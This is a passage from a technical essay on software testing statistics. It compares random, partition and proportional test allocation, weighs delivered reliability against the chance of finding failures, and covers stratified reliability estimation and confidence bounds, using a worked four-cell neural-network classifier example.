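| Proportional: 120, 50, 20, 10 | 0.794 | 0.779 |
| Halfway: 85, 50, 35, 30 | 0.986 | 0.657 |
| Equal: 50, 50, 50, 50 | 0.999 | 0.467 |
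| Everything in D: 0, 0, 0, 200 | 1.000 | 0 |

For example, proportional allocation in the main version misses every mistake with probability 0.998^50 × 0.99^20 × 0.88^10 = 0.206. Cell A contributes no factor because it never fails.

Proportional allocation beats random testing in both columns, but by less than two percentage points. Equal allocation is almost certain to find a mistake in the main version, because it puts 50 tests in a cell where the network fails on 12% of inputs. In the unfavourable variant, all the mistakes are in cell A, which gets 50 tests instead of 120, so equal allocation finds a mistake less than half the time.

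If these two versions are the only possibilities, a tester must be about 60% sure that the mistakes are in the rare cells before equal allocation becomes a better choice than proportional allocation. At even odds, the average probability of success is 0.73 for equal allocation, 0.79 for proportional allocation, and 0.82 for the halfway allocation. Thirty tests are enough to find a mistake in D about 98% of the time, so most of the remaining tests are more useful elsewhere.

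Chen and Yu showed that a tester can beat random testing by knowing only the order of the subdomains' failure rates and giving higher sampling rates to subdomains with higher failure rates. Leung and colleagues call this a "follow-the-crowd" strategy. Equal allocation fits this strategy in the main version, where D has both the highest failure rate and the highest sampling rate, but not in the unfavourable variant, where the cell with all the mistakes has the lowest sampling rate.

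Chan and colleagues suggest estimating the order from the complexity of each function or from records of past failures. They also show that moving a test to a subdomain with a higher failure rate never lowers the probability of finding a failure. They advise against putting all the tests in the worst subdomain, even though this result implies it, because a program with several faults is unlikely to have all its failures in one place and because testers usually have other goals, such as trying every function. The tester may also have picked the wrong subdomain, as in the last row of the table.

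Even knowing how many failing inputs each subdomain contains may help less than one would expect. In *An Analysis of Output-Based Partition Testing for Heuristic Classification Expert Systems* (1993), Zualkernan and Lin simulated the testing of rule-based programs that sort cases into categories, such as the medical program MYCIN. They gave each subdomain tests in proportion to its number of failing inputs. This found up to 47% more failures than random testing, but it was hardly more likely to find at least one, and it found failures in fewer subdomains. However, the simulated programs failed on between a third and two thirds of a subdomain's inputs on average. With failure rates that high, a handful of tests will find a failure under almost any allocation, so these results are weak evidence about programs that rarely fail.

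### Ntafos's objections

Ntafos (2001) observes in *On comparisons of random, partition, and proportional partition testing* that recent studies had turned to proportional allocation. Ntafos, who had run the 1984 simulations with Duran, had criticised this rule in 1998 as infeasible and unrealistic. Chen and colleagues answered that criticism in detail.

Part of the dispute arose because Ntafos mistakenly thought Chen and Yu were recommending proportional allocation as the optimal way to do partition testing. Chen and colleagues replied that they had never called it optimal. They recommend it to testers who know nothing about where the failures are, and consider it unsuitable for testers who would accept a higher risk for the chance of a better result.

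Ntafos also objected that exact proportional allocation may take an enormous number of tests. For example, a subdomain with a millionth of the inputs gets its first test only when the whole domain gets a million. Chen and colleagues replied that nobody had proposed running so many tests, since testers can use an approximation such as the maximin algorithm. Their reply is reasonable, but the approximation loses the strict guarantee.

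A deeper objection was that proportional allocation makes partition testing, the stronger method, behave like random testing, the weaker one. Random testing already gives each subdomain its proportional share on average, and the two methods become the same as the number of tests grows. Chen and colleagues disputed that partition testing is stronger, since a bad allocation can make it much weaker than random testing. They also argued that their rule puts at least one test in every subdomain, including tiny ones that random tests would probably miss.

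Ntafos seems to have the stronger argument about the exact rule. If a subdomain's exact share is at least one test, its weight is at least 1/n, and n random tests reach it with a probability of at least 0.63. So a subdomain that random tests would probably miss has an exact share of less than one test. Giving it a whole test departs from proportional allocation, and much of the advantage that Chen and colleagues describe comes from this departure. In the ten-test example, cell D gets twice its share, which accounts for most of the gain in the main version.

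The last objection was that the gain didn't justify the effort. In Ntafos's simulations, proportional partition testing was usually only slightly better than random testing. Going from 100 tests to 4,000 raised its probability of finding at least one failure from 93% to 99.95%, and Ntafos thought it made no sense to run 3,900 more tests for that. Chen and colleagues replied that both methods were already close to 100% in most of these simulations, so neither could be far ahead, and that the last few percentage points may be a matter of life and death in a safety-critical system. The probability of missing every failure did fall from 7% to 0.05%, a factor of 140. But random testing also improves with more tests, so this drop is a reason to run more tests and doesn't show that the partition was worth the effort.

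### When the failure rates are uncertain

These comparisons all treat the failure rates as fixed numbers. Gutjahr (1999), in *Partition testing vs. random testing*, modelled them as random variables instead, because a tester doesn't know them before testing. If the failure rates are independent and have the same expected value in every subdomain, partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure, and with k subdomains it can be up to k times as likely. In the worst case for partition testing, the failure rates are known and equal, and the two methods are equally likely to find a failure.

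The reason is easiest to see with one test in each of k subdomains, all with the same expected failure rate μ. Each test then fails with probability μ, independently of the others, so partition testing finds a failure with probability 1 − (1 − μ)^k. In random testing, all k tests depend on the same overall failure rate θ. Its expected value is also μ, but if θ is high, several tests fail when one would be enough, and if θ is low, all the tests probably pass. Averaging 1 − (1 − θ)^k over the possible values of θ therefore gives at most 1 − (1 − μ)^k.

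The 1984 simulations fit this model because Duran and Ntafos drew the failure rates from one distribution, regardless of the weights. Partition testing therefore did better than random testing on average, but only modestly, because the weights were not extremely unequal.

Partition testing's advantage approaches a factor of k only when one subdomain contains almost all the inputs and each subdomain fails either always or never. Suppose there are 25 subdomains, and each independently has a 1% chance of failing on all its inputs and otherwise fails on none. One test in each finds a failure with probability 1 − 0.99^25 = 0.22. Nearly all random tests land in the largest subdomain, so they find a failure with probability about 0.01. Partition testing is therefore about 22 times as likely to find a failure.

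But there is a 1% chance that this program fails on almost every input in use, and otherwise it almost never fails. A developer would notice such frequent failures within a few runs, long before anyone drew up a partition. Once the developer knows that the huge subdomain usually works, its expected failure rate no longer equals that of the others, and the case for partition testing depends on believing that the small subdomains have higher failure rates.

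In less extreme cases, partition testing has only a small advantage when the cells have equal expected failure rates. Suppose the four failure rates from the main version of the classifier are assigned to the cells at random, so that the rate of 0.12 is as likely to belong to busy cell A as to rare cell D. The rates are then not quite independent, but their expected values are equal. One test in each cell still finds a mistake with probability 0.13. Four random tests find one with an average probability of about 0.12, compared with 0.03 when the high rate is in D.

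The assumption of equal expectations can also be wrong in either direction. Programmers may have taken less care over rarely used functions, which would favour partition testing even more than Gutjahr's model does. Or the program may handle inputs in the rare subdomains easily, for example by rejecting them at once. Hamlet and Taylor's hidden subdomains that never fail are an extreme case, and they favour random testing.

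## Does finding more failures make a program more reliable?

So far, one testing method has counted as better than another if it was more likely to find a failure. This measure treats all failures alike, although users may run into one every day and another almost never. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) cite a 1984 study of conventional software by Adams, which found that roughly a third of the bugs would take about 5,000 years of ordinary use to show up. Programmers could fix a dozen of these bugs without users noticing any difference.

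Frankl and colleagues therefore compare methods by *delivered reliability*, the program's reliability after programmers have fixed every failure the tests found. They still consider the probability of finding a failure useful for deciding when to stop testing. Finding no failures is more reassuring when the test set was very likely to find one than when it was weak.

Operational testing follows the operational profile, while debug testing looks for failures, either across the whole domain or with a fixed number of tests in each subdomain. Most partition testing is therefore debug testing.

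### One failure region

A *failure region* is a set of inputs whose failures a single fix removes. In the faulty triangle program, 5, 5, 3 and all similar triples form one failure region, because correcting the one condition that compares only the first two sides removes all of their failures.

Let q be the region's failure rate, the probability that an input in real use falls in it. Let d be its *detection rate*, the probability that a debug test falls in it.

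Suppose the program has only this one region. T independent debug tests all miss it with probability (1 − d)^T. In that case the program still has failure rate q, and otherwise the fix brings the failure rate down to zero. The expected remaining failure rate is therefore

q(1 − d)^T

For operational testing it is q(1 − q)^T, since the tests follow real use. Debug testing leaves the program more reliable than operational testing does exactly when d is greater than q. With a single region, that is also exactly when debug testing is more likely to find a failure, so the old and new measures agree.

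The two kinds of test may differ in cost. If the budget pays for either T_D debug tests or T_O operational tests, debug testing is better when (1 − d)^(T_D) is smaller than (1 − q)^(T_O). For small q and d this is roughly

d T_D > q T_O

If a debug test takes ten times as much work, perhaps because somebody has to invent it and check the output by hand, its detection rate must be more than ten times q.

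### Several failure regions

If a program has several regions that don't overlap, their contributions to the expected remaining failure rate add up. The total is Σ q_i (1 − d_i)^T for debug testing without subdomains and Σ q_i (1 − q_i)^T for operational testing. With subdomains, the tester calculates each region's chance of going undetected using the tests in the subdomains it touches.

We can apply this to the four-cell classifier if we assume that one fix removes all the mistakes in a cell. In the main version, putting all 200 tests in cell D is certain to find a mistake, but fixing D leaves the mistakes in B and C, which cause a failure rate of 0.0015. Putting 50 tests in each cell is very slightly less likely to find a mistake, but it leaves a lower expected failure rate after fixes, about 0.0011.

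Debug testing is certainly better if d_i is greater than q_i for every region. Frankl and colleagues suspect that testers who trust debug testing usually believe something like this, which they call a very strong assumption. If it holds only for the small regions, testers may face what the paper calls the "debugger's nightmare", in which they keep finding and fixing failures that hardly matter while the serious ones remain.

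Pizza and Strigini (1998), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs*, give a numerical example based on a population of programs that a development team might have written, because a tester doesn't know which mistakes the team made. Each program may contain up to 10 large failure regions, with a failure rate of 0.002 each, and up to 20 small ones, with a failure rate of 0.00002 each. Each large region has a 10% chance of being in the program and each small one a 90% chance, so the average program has one large region and 18 small ones. A debug test hits any given region with probability 0.000135, whatever its size.

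Debug testing starts out slightly ahead on the old measure, because its first test finds a failure with probability 0.00256, compared with 0.00236 for the first operational test. The expected failure rates after testing and fixing are as follows.

| Number of tests | Debug testing | Operational testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00236 | 0.00236 |
| 8,192 | 0.00078 | 0.00031 |
| 16,384 | 0.00026 | 0.00026 |
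| 32,768 | 0.00003 | 0.00019 |

After 8,192 tests, debug testing leaves a failure rate two and a half times as high as operational testing does, because most of the failures it finds are in small regions. Operational testing has removed nearly all the large regions by then, but it finds the small ones very slowly, so debug testing eventually achieves the lower failure rate.

Even with a perfect partition, debug testing can be more likely to find a failure at first and still leave the program less reliable than operational testing would. In a second example, Pizza and Strigini imagine a tester who has a separate homogeneous subdomain for each of 52 possible failure regions. The tester tries one input from each subdomain in random order, without knowing which regions exist or which are large. The first test finds a failure with probability 0.42, compared with 0.10 for operational testing. After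 32 tests, however, the average failure rate is 0.039 with debug testing and 0.026 with operational testing.

Debug testing catches up after 40 tests and has removed every failure after 52. These programs fail unrealistically often because Pizza and Strigini scaled the example down to make it computable. But a real program may have far more possible failure regions than the tester has tests, so testing may well end before debug testing catches up.

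The mismatch between the two measures can also favour debug testing. Frankl and colleagues describe a program with 20 subdomains, each containing one failure region. One region has a failure rate of 0.001, and a test in its subdomain hits it with probability 0.05. The other 19 have failure rates of 0.0001, and tests in their subdomains hit them with probability 0.00001. The tester runs 400 tests, with 20 in each subdomain under debug testing.

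| After 400 tests | Debug testing | Operational testing |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of finding a failure | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Expected remaining failure rate | 0.00226 | 0.00250 |

In an example from Frankl and colleagues, operational testing is more likely to find a failure but at first leaves a less reliable program. This is because it often finds a small failure region, whereas debug testing, when it finds one, almost always finds the large one. After about 1,318 tests, operational testing leaves the more reliable program, and after 10,000 the expected failure rate is 0.0007 for operational testing and still 0.0019 for debug testing. Frankl and colleagues admit that the example is contrived and the advantage slight. They think the probability of finding a failure is more likely to mislead people who do debug testing.

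They also work out how a debug tester should divide a fixed total detection rate among the failure regions. With only one test, the tester should put all of it on the region with the highest failure rate. With more tests, the tester will probably find that region anyway and should shift some of the detection rate to smaller ones. At the optimum, q_i (1 − d_i)^(T−1) is the same for every region that gets a share, because T times this expression is the amount by which the remaining failure rate falls per unit of extra detection rate.

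So the better method depends on how many tests are left and what programmers have already fixed. Frankl and colleagues suggest using different methods at different stages. *Combining Operational and Debug Testing for Improving Reliability* (Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2013) later took up the idea of combining them.

### Averages and targets

A customer who buys one program may care more about the chance of getting a bad one than about the average failure rate. In Pizza and Strigini's first example, debug testing gives a far lower average failure rate than operational testing after 32,768 tests. But about 1.2% of the debug-tested programs still contain a large failure region, compared with practically none of the operationally tested ones.

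Frankl and colleagues show a similar effect when the goal is to reach a target failure rate. Their program has one failure region that contributes 0.01 to its failure rate and five that contribute 0.001 each, for a total of 0.015. The target is at most 0.01, which programmers can reach by removing either the large region or all five small ones. Debug testing runs one test in each of six subdomains, hitting the large region with probability 0.01 and each small one with probability 0.5. Operational testing also runs six tests.

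Debug testing finds at least one failure 97% of the time, compared with 9% for operational testing, and its average remaining failure rate is a little lower (0.0124 against 0.0144). But it reaches the target only about 4% of the time, compared with about 6% for operational testing, because only one of the six debug tests can hit the large region, while any of the six operational tests can.

If the debug tester is certain to hit four of the small regions but has only a 1% chance of hitting the fifth, the probability of reaching the target drops to 2%. This result depends heavily on the target. Removing four small regions lowers the failure rate to 0.011, so debug testing would be certain to meet a slightly looser target. The 1.2% of bad programs in Pizza and Strigini's example is more convincing because those programs are far worse than the average rather than just above a threshold.

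### When the fix is retraining

All these calculations assume a perfect oracle, meaning that testers notice every failure. They also assume that failure regions don't overlap, and that each fix removes exactly one region and adds no new failures. Frankl and colleagues made these assumptions to keep the model simple, and they doubt that real fixes work this way even in ordinary software.

Retraining a neural network clearly breaks the assumption about fixes. A programmer can correct one condition in the triangle program and leave the rest alone, but retraining adjusts weights that the network uses for all its inputs, so any output may change. Retraining on one failure may also repair part of another group of failures, and a second training run may repair a different part. It is then hard to say what the separate regions are. (The oracle assumption has nothing to do with retraining. It depends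 on whoever checks the labels.)

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 repair methods on image classifiers. The methods that retrain or fine-tune the whole network corrected 14.8% of its errors on average, but they also changed its answers from right to wrong on 1.94% of all test inputs. Since most answers were right to begin with, these effects nearly cancelled out, and accuracy rose by only 0.17% on average. Methods that adjusted selected neurons lowered accuracy by about 1%.

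More cautious repairs cause fewer new failures but also correct fewer existing ones. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2025) describes attempts at Fujitsu to repair a classifier of car images by changing a small number of weights. Repairs that were required to cause no new failures in either the training or the test data corrected hardly any misclassified images, sometimes one or none.

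Updates to language models have similar side effects. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of small open models. In each of five updates within a model family, the new version was better on average but failed on 10 to 17 programming problems that the old one had solved, out of at most 125. These were general upgrades rather than repairs, so the results are weak evidence of how much damage a small, targeted retraining would do.

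The formula for one region is easy to extend. Let r be the failure rate that retraining adds elsewhere, after subtracting any other failures it happens to repair. The expected failure rate after testing and retraining is then

q(1 − d)^T + r[1 − (1 − d)^T]

Fixing a failure by retraining makes a network more reliable only if the rate of new failures, r, is smaller than the rate of the failures removed, q. Suppose a debug test exposes a failure region that users reach once in 100,000 inputs, and retraining removes it but breaks one ordinary input in 1,000. The new failures occur 100 times as often as the old ones did. In the original testing model, where fixes introduce no new failures, searching for rare failures could at worst waste effort, but with retraining it can make the network less reliable.

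This is a good reason to look for failures that matter in use. Zhao and colleagues propose searching for misclassified inputs near those that users often supply, retraining the network on them, and reassessing its reliability before the next round. Their paper is a research plan without results, but the repeated assessment is sensible because retraining may not improve the network.

### Achieving reliability and demonstrating it

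If a program's failures are extremely rare in use, operational testing has almost no chance of finding them. Debug testing is then the only realistic way to make the program more reliable, provided the tester looks where the failures are. But Frankl and colleagues point out that debug testing can't demonstrate the resulting reliability, because the rate at which it detects failures need not be related to the failure rate in use.

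Their program with 20 subdomains illustrates the problem. Suppose programmers have fixed the large region and the tester then runs 500 debug tests in each of the other 19 subdomains. There is a 91% chance that all 9,500 tests succeed, even though the program still fails about once in 530 uses. Running 2,000 operational tests would have a 98% chance of exposing a failure. But if a program fails only once in many millions of uses, even operational testing would take too many tests to be feasible. Debug testing may therefore make a program very reliable, but nobody could demonstrate that by testing.

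## How much does a partition improve a reliability estimate?

Testers can estimate reliability from tests that don't follow the operational profile if they know how the tests differ from it. Suppose the tester of the four-cell classifier runs 50 tests in each cell and sees 0, 0, 1 and 6 mistakes. Seven mistakes in 200 tests is 3.5%, far more than users would experience, because cell D got a quarter of the tests but gets only 5% of the inputs in real use. If the tester multiplies each cell's observed failure rate by its operational weight and adds the results, the estimate is 0.10 × 1/50 + 0.05 × 6/50 = 0.008, which is close to the true rate of 0.0075.

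In general, if f_i of the n_i tests in subdomain i fail, the estimate of θ is

Σ p_i f_i / n_i

Statisticians call this *stratified sampling*. Pollsters use it when they question a fixed number of people in each age group and weight the answers by the group's size. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning correct on average, if the weights are right, every subdomain gets at least one test, and the tests within each subdomain follow the operational profile. The allocation of tests then affects only how widely the estimate scatters around the true value.

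### Brown and Lipow's estimate

The method predates the 1984 simulations. Farr (1983) reviewed it for the US Navy in *A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation*, along with the simpler Nelson model. In the Nelson model, the tester draws n inputs from the operational profile, counts f failures and estimates the reliability as 1 − f/n. To build the profile, Nelson suggested dividing the range of each input variable into intervals and giving each interval a probability. For example, if users expect about a quarter of the distances they enter into a program to exceed 3,500 nautical miles, the interval above 3,500 gets a probability of 1/4.

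Brown and Lipow proposed the stratified estimate in 1975. According to Farr, they wanted to correct for testers who choose inputs that stress a program, which makes it look less reliable than it is. They divided the input domain into regions that were supposed to be homogeneous. Farr objected that nobody can determine such regions and that subjective judgements about the weights introduce a lot of error.

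The second objection is more serious because the estimate is unbiased for any partition, homogeneous or not. A later report by Thayer, whose 1978 book recommended random testing, combined Nelson's model with stratification and gave a formula for the variance and the allocation that minimizes it. Software engineers therefore had most of the statistical theory before they began comparing random and partition testing by their chance of finding a failure.

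### The variance of the estimate

A single test in subdomain i fails with probability θ_i, so the observed failure rate f_i/n_i has variance θ_i(1 − θ_i)/n_i. The tests are independent, so the variance of the whole estimate is

Σ p_i² θ_i(1 − θ_i) / n_i

For n random tests, the variance of the estimate is θ(1 − θ)/n. Its square root is the *standard error*, roughly the amount by which the estimate typically differs from the true value.

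Under proportional allocation, n_i = n p_i, and the formula simplifies to

Σ p_i θ_i(1 − θ_i) / n = θ(1 − θ)/n − V/n

where V = Σ p_i(θ_i − θ)² is again the variance of the failure rate across the subdomains. V is never negative, so proportional allocation always gives an estimate at least as precise as random testing does. The two are equally precise only if all the subdomains have the same failure rate.

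The results of random testing vary because both the number of tests that land in each subdomain and the number of those tests that fail are random. Proportional allocation fixes the number of tests in each subdomain, so only the number of failures still varies.

If every subdomain is homogeneous, θ_i(1 − θ_i) is zero everywhere, and one test per subdomain gives the failure rate exactly. Homogeneity is therefore more valuable for estimating reliability than for finding failures. A test in a subdomain where every input succeeds finds no failures, but it is enough to determine that subdomain's failure rate. However, the tester can't establish from that test alone that the subdomain is homogeneous.

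### The optimal allocation

Let σ_i be the square root of θ_i(1 − θ_i), which is the standard deviation of a single test in subdomain i. The variance of the estimate is smallest when n_i is proportional to p_i σ_i. This rule is called *Neyman allocation*, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. It follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

(Σ p_i σ_i)² ≤ (Σ p_i² σ_i² / n_i) × (Σ n_i)

The first factor on the right is the variance of the estimate, and the second is n. The variance is therefore at least (Σ p_i σ_i)²/n, and it equals this minimum exactly when n_i is proportional to p_i σ_i.

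*Weighted Statistical Testing*, a dissertation from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, also shows that Neyman allocation reduces the variance by Σ p_i(σ_i − σ̄)²/n more than proportional allocation does, where σ̄ is the weighted average of the standard deviations σ_i. Proportional allocation reduces the variance when the failure rates differ, and Neyman allocation reduces it further when the standard deviations differ too.

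The table gives the standard errors for 200 tests of the four-cell classifier.

| Allocation to A, B, C, D | Main version | Unfavourable variant |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 0.0061 | 0.0061 |
| Proportional: 120, 50, 20, 10 | 0.0058 | 0.0061 |
| Halfway: 85, 50, 35, 30 | 0.0038 | 0.0072 |
| Equal: 50, 50, 50, 50 | 0.0031 | 0.0094 |
| Optimal for the main version: 0, 60, 53, 87 | 0.0026 | estimate is always 0 |

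In the main version, for example, equal allocation gives a variance of (0.25² × 0.001996 + 0.10² × 0.0099 + 0.05² × 0.1056)/50, or about 0.0000098, and so a standard deviation of 0.0031.

In the main version, a random tester would need about 220 tests to match the precision of proportional allocation, 760 to match equal allocation and 1,070 to match optimal allocation. In the unfavourable variant, 84 random tests give as precise an estimate as 200 equally allocated ones.

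Even the best of these estimates is rough. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the failure rate would take about 13,200 random tests of the main version, 12,000 proportional ones or 2,500 optimal ones.

The last row of the table shows the danger of trusting an optimal allocation. The allocation gives cell A no tests because the network never fails there in the main version. If all the mistakes are actually in A, the tester sees none, assumes that A has none, and estimates a failure rate of zero with no apparent uncertainty.

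If the σ_i are all equal, Neyman allocation is the same as proportional allocation, so proportional allocation is a natural choice for a tester who has no reason to think that one subdomain fails more often than another. It is also the only allocation that never gives a less precise estimate than random testing, for much the same reason that it is the only universally safe one. If the only failures are a few in a subdomain j that gets less than its proportional share of tests, the variance is about n p_j/n_j times that of random testing, and this factor is greater than 1.

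### Learning the failure rates along the way

Neyman allocation requires the failure rates, which the tester is trying to estimate. One remedy is to start with a few tests in every subdomain and use the results to allocate the rest.

This works poorly when failures are rare. Suppose the tester of the main version begins with 20 tests in each cell. The tester finds at least one mistake in cell D 92% of the time, but finds none in either B or C 79% of the time. If the tester then puts the remaining 120 tests in D, the allocation is 20, 20, 20 and 140, and the standard error is 0.0036. That is better than random testing but worse than giving each cell 50 tests, because B and C together account for a fifth of the failure rate.

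*Weighted Statistical Testing* adjusts the allocation of tests as results come in and keeps the tests close to the operational profile. The dissertation criticises an earlier adaptive method that could send all the tests to whichever subdomain first revealed a failure. That method's designers avoided this only by accepting a biased estimate.

*RELAI testing* (Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2016) uses an adaptive scheme both to look for failures whose removal will improve the delivered reliability and to keep a running estimate of the reliability reached. In separate experiments on four applications, the scheme did substantially better than methods designed for only one of these purposes.

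Testers can also draw more tests from regions they suspect are prone to failure and still obtain an unbiased estimate, as Pietrantuono and Russo (2018) do in *Probabilistic sampling-based testing for accelerated reliability assessment*. The estimate stays unbiased because, as in the stratified estimate, a failure in a region with ten times its share of tests counts only a tenth as much. A wrong suspicion makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as every region that can fail has some chance of being tested. For example, equal allocation in the unfavourable variant has a standard error 50% larger than that of random testing, but its estimate is still correct on average.

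### Why rare failures leave little to gain

The share of the random-testing variance that proportional allocation removes is V divided by θ(1 − θ). This share can never exceed the failure rate of the worst subdomain. To see why, call that rate θ_max. Since no θ_i is larger, Σ p_i θ_i² is at most θ_max × θ, so V is at most θ(θ_max − θ). Dividing by θ(1 − θ) gives

share removed ≤ (θ_max − θ)/(1 − θ) ≤ θ_max

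Proportional allocation removes 9% of the variance in the main version of the classifier, where the worst cell fails on 12% of its inputs, but only 0.5% in the unfavourable variant, where the worst cell fails on 1.25%. If a program fails on at most one input in a thousand in every subdomain, proportional allocation can reduce the number of tests needed by at most about one in a thousand.

To halve the standard error, a tester has to remove three quarters of the variance. With proportional allocation, this is possible only if most of the program's failures are in subdomains where it fails on at least 75% of inputs, so the partition must already nearly isolate the faults.

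The gain from Neyman allocation doesn't shrink in the same way, because it depends on the ratios between the failure rates. If we divide all four failure rates in the main version by 100, proportional allocation removes only 0.09% of the variance, while Neyman allocation still removes about 80%. But the ratios are then much harder to discover. Cell D fails on 0.12% of its inputs, so the tester would need about 830 tests there, on average, to see the first failure. When failures are rare, any large gain in precision requires an unequal allocation based on something other than the failures observed so far.

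### Wrong weights

Suppose the tester uses estimated weights in place of the true p_i. On average, the estimate of θ is then off by

Σ (estimated p_i − p_i) θ_i

Errors in the assumed share of inputs each cell receives bias the estimate, and running more tests doesn't reduce that bias. For example, a tester may believe that cell A receives 63% of the inputs and cell D 2%, when the true figures are 60% and 5%. Cell A never fails in the main version, so only the error for D matters. D's failure rate is 0.12, so the bias is (0.02 − 0.05) × 0.12 = −0.0036, and the estimate centres on 0.0039, about half the true failure rate.

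With 50 tests per cell, the standard error is 0.0023, so the tester knows the estimate is rough. With 5,000 tests per cell, it drops to 0.0002. The tester would then confidently report a failure rate of about 0.0039, even though the true rate would be about 15 standard errors away.

Both sets of weights add up to 1, so the errors in the weights add up to zero. If every subdomain had the same failure rate, these errors would cancel in the estimate. Wrong weights can therefore harm the estimate only when failure rates differ between subdomains, and those differences also make a partition useful.

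The weights are easy to estimate from a record of real inputs, because counting the inputs in each cell doesn't require an oracle. Counting m inputs adds about V/m to the variance of the estimate. In the main version, 10,000 recorded inputs would add so little that the standard error for equal allocation would still round to 0.0031. Without such a record, the tester has to judge the weights, as Farr feared. Random testing with inputs generated from an invented profile has the same problem, though the weights are less visible.

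The way tests are chosen within a subdomain can also bias the estimate. Suppose cell D has two halves of equal size, users send nine inputs from the first half for each one from the second, and the network fails on 10% of inputs in the first and 30% in the second. D's failure rate in use is 0.12, as before. But a tester who samples D uniformly will measure 0.20, and the estimate of θ will be too high by 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.004. *Weighted Statistical Testing* identifies this mistake in earlier work, which treated the stratified estimate as unbiased under uniform sampling. That is generally true only if all inputs are equally likely in use.

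Uniform sampling does little harm to the estimate only if the subdomains are so small that usage or failure rates hardly vary inside them.

### One test per subdomain

In practice the tester doesn't know the θ_i and has to estimate the standard error from the test results as well. If r_i is the observed failure rate f_i/n_i, an unbiased estimate of the variance in subdomain i is r_i(1 − r_i)/(n_i − 1). A single test result can't be used to estimate how much results vary within the subdomain. The formula gives 0/0 in that case, because r_i is either 0 or 1 and n_i − 1 is zero.

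The two aims of testing therefore conflict. If the domain is easy to divide, Chen and colleagues recommend looking for failures by running one test in each of n equal subdomains. This design also gives an estimate of θ at least as precise as before, but the tester can't measure how precise it is.

With only one test per subdomain, the tester can still estimate the variance by treating the tests as random and using r(1 − r)/(n − 1), where r is the overall share of failures. On average this overstates the variance, which is safer than understating it, and the excess is small when failures are rare. The tester can also merge neighbouring subdomains into pairs with two tests each. This too tends to overstate the variance, because it counts the difference between the two subdomains as random variation.

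Even many tests per cell may not be enough if they all succeed. In the unfavourable variant, 50 tests in each cell reveal no mistakes 53% of the time. The estimated failure rate and its estimated standard error are then both zero, so the tester needs an upper confidence bound instead.

### Letting a program find the groups

A good partition for estimation puts most failures into a few subdomains with high failure rates. Podgurski and Yang suggested in 1993 that cluster analysis, which automatically groups similar items, could produce such a partition from the way a program runs. Podgurski and colleagues developed the idea in a 1999 article on estimating software reliability by stratified sampling.

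The method starts with a large set of recorded executions from real use. Each has a profile that describes what the program did, such as how often it ran each part of its code. A clustering program groups executions with similar profiles, and people then check a sample from each group. This suits software whose runs are easy to record but laborious to check. It also avoids subjective weights, because each group's weight is its share of the recorded executions. *Weighted Statistical Testing* describes work of this kind in which the researchers collected the profiles with capture-and-replay tools and used only an equal stratification, so there was probably room for a better allocation.

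Podgurski and colleagues reported that the method could significantly reduce the effort of estimating reliability. The reduction depends on how concentrated the failures are in particular groups. Suppose 75 of 10,000 recorded executions failed, and the clustering program puts 60 of these in a group of 100. Proportional allocation then cuts the estimate's variance by 48%, so about 105 checks give the same precision as 200 random ones. If the 75 failures are scattered over all the groups, the partition barely reduces the variance.

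There is some evidence that failures collect in this way. *Finding failures by cluster analysis of execution profiles*, by Dickinson, Leon and Podgurski, compared several ways of selecting executions to check. Its results suggest that cluster-based selection finds failures more effectively than simple random sampling. This supports the idea that failing executions have unusual profiles, but a method that finds more failures doesn't necessarily estimate their frequency more precisely.

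Grouping similar items can make an estimate worse. *CPU Simulation Using Two-Phase Stratified Sampling* (2026) examines ways to predict a processor's performance from simulations of small pieces of a program's run. One method, which grouped the pieces by the blocks of code they executed, gave less precise estimates than random sampling for about half the applications. In one case for the compiler gcc, its margin of error exceeded 70%, while random samples of 20 pieces had margins somewhat above 30%.

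The margin for gcc fell to 35% with 50 groups and 10.5% with 1,000. Random samples also improved as they grew, and they remained more efficient. Groups based on detailed performance measurements of a baseline processor did much better, with most margins below 10% even for the processor design that differed most from the baseline.

Proportional allocation is never worse than random sampling in the simple model, so the loss presumably came from groups whose sample counts didn't match their weight and internal variation. Pieces that execute the same code can still differ greatly in speed, for example because they wait for different data from memory. Similarly, two runs of a program may follow the same path but only one may fail. Grouping by a similarity that is easy to measure therefore improves the estimate only to the extent that the similarity predicts failure.

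## What can be concluded when no test fails?

A program that passes every test may still fail in use. The results only make a high failure rate implausible, because a program that failed often would probably have failed at least once during testing. Testers express this with an *upper confidence bound*, a value from a method that has only a small, stated probability of giving a bound below the true failure rate.

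### The bound for random tests

If the failure rate is θ, n random tests all succeed with probability (1 − θ)^n. The tester chooses an error probability α, such as 0.05 for 95% confidence, and looks for the failure rate u at which n successes would have exactly this probability:

(1 − u)^n = α

Solving for u gives the bound:

u = 1 − α^(1/n)

If θ is greater than u, the probability of n successes is less than α. A tester who claims after n successes that the failure rate is at most u therefore has a less than α chance of making a false claim. The 95% describes how often the method avoids a false claim, not the probability that this program's failure rate is below u. That probability would also depend on what the tester believed before testing.

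If n random tests all pass, the upper bound u on the failure rate at confidence 1 − α is about ln(1/α)/n when u is small. This is 3.0/n at 95% confidence and 4.6/n at 99%. After 200 random tests of the four-cell classifier with no failures, the 95% bound is 0.0149, about twice the true failure rate of 0.0075.

*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) describes a test of this kind at the British nuclear power station Sizewell B. Engineers ran the reactor's protection software on 5,000 simulated incidents to support a claim that it fails at most once in 1,000. At 99% confidence the formula requires 4,603 successes, so 5,000 left a small margin.

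The formula applies only if the tests follow the operational profile, the tests are independent and the testers notice every failure. A reactor protection system comes close to meeting the last two conditions. It normally restarts from the same state after each incident, and since every simulated incident should shut the reactor down, a failure is easy to recognise. If a test fails, the engineers must correct the software and restart the count from zero. For systems whose tests may influence one another, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) derives cautious bounds that include the assessor's doubts about independence.

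### A hundred tests against 4.6 million

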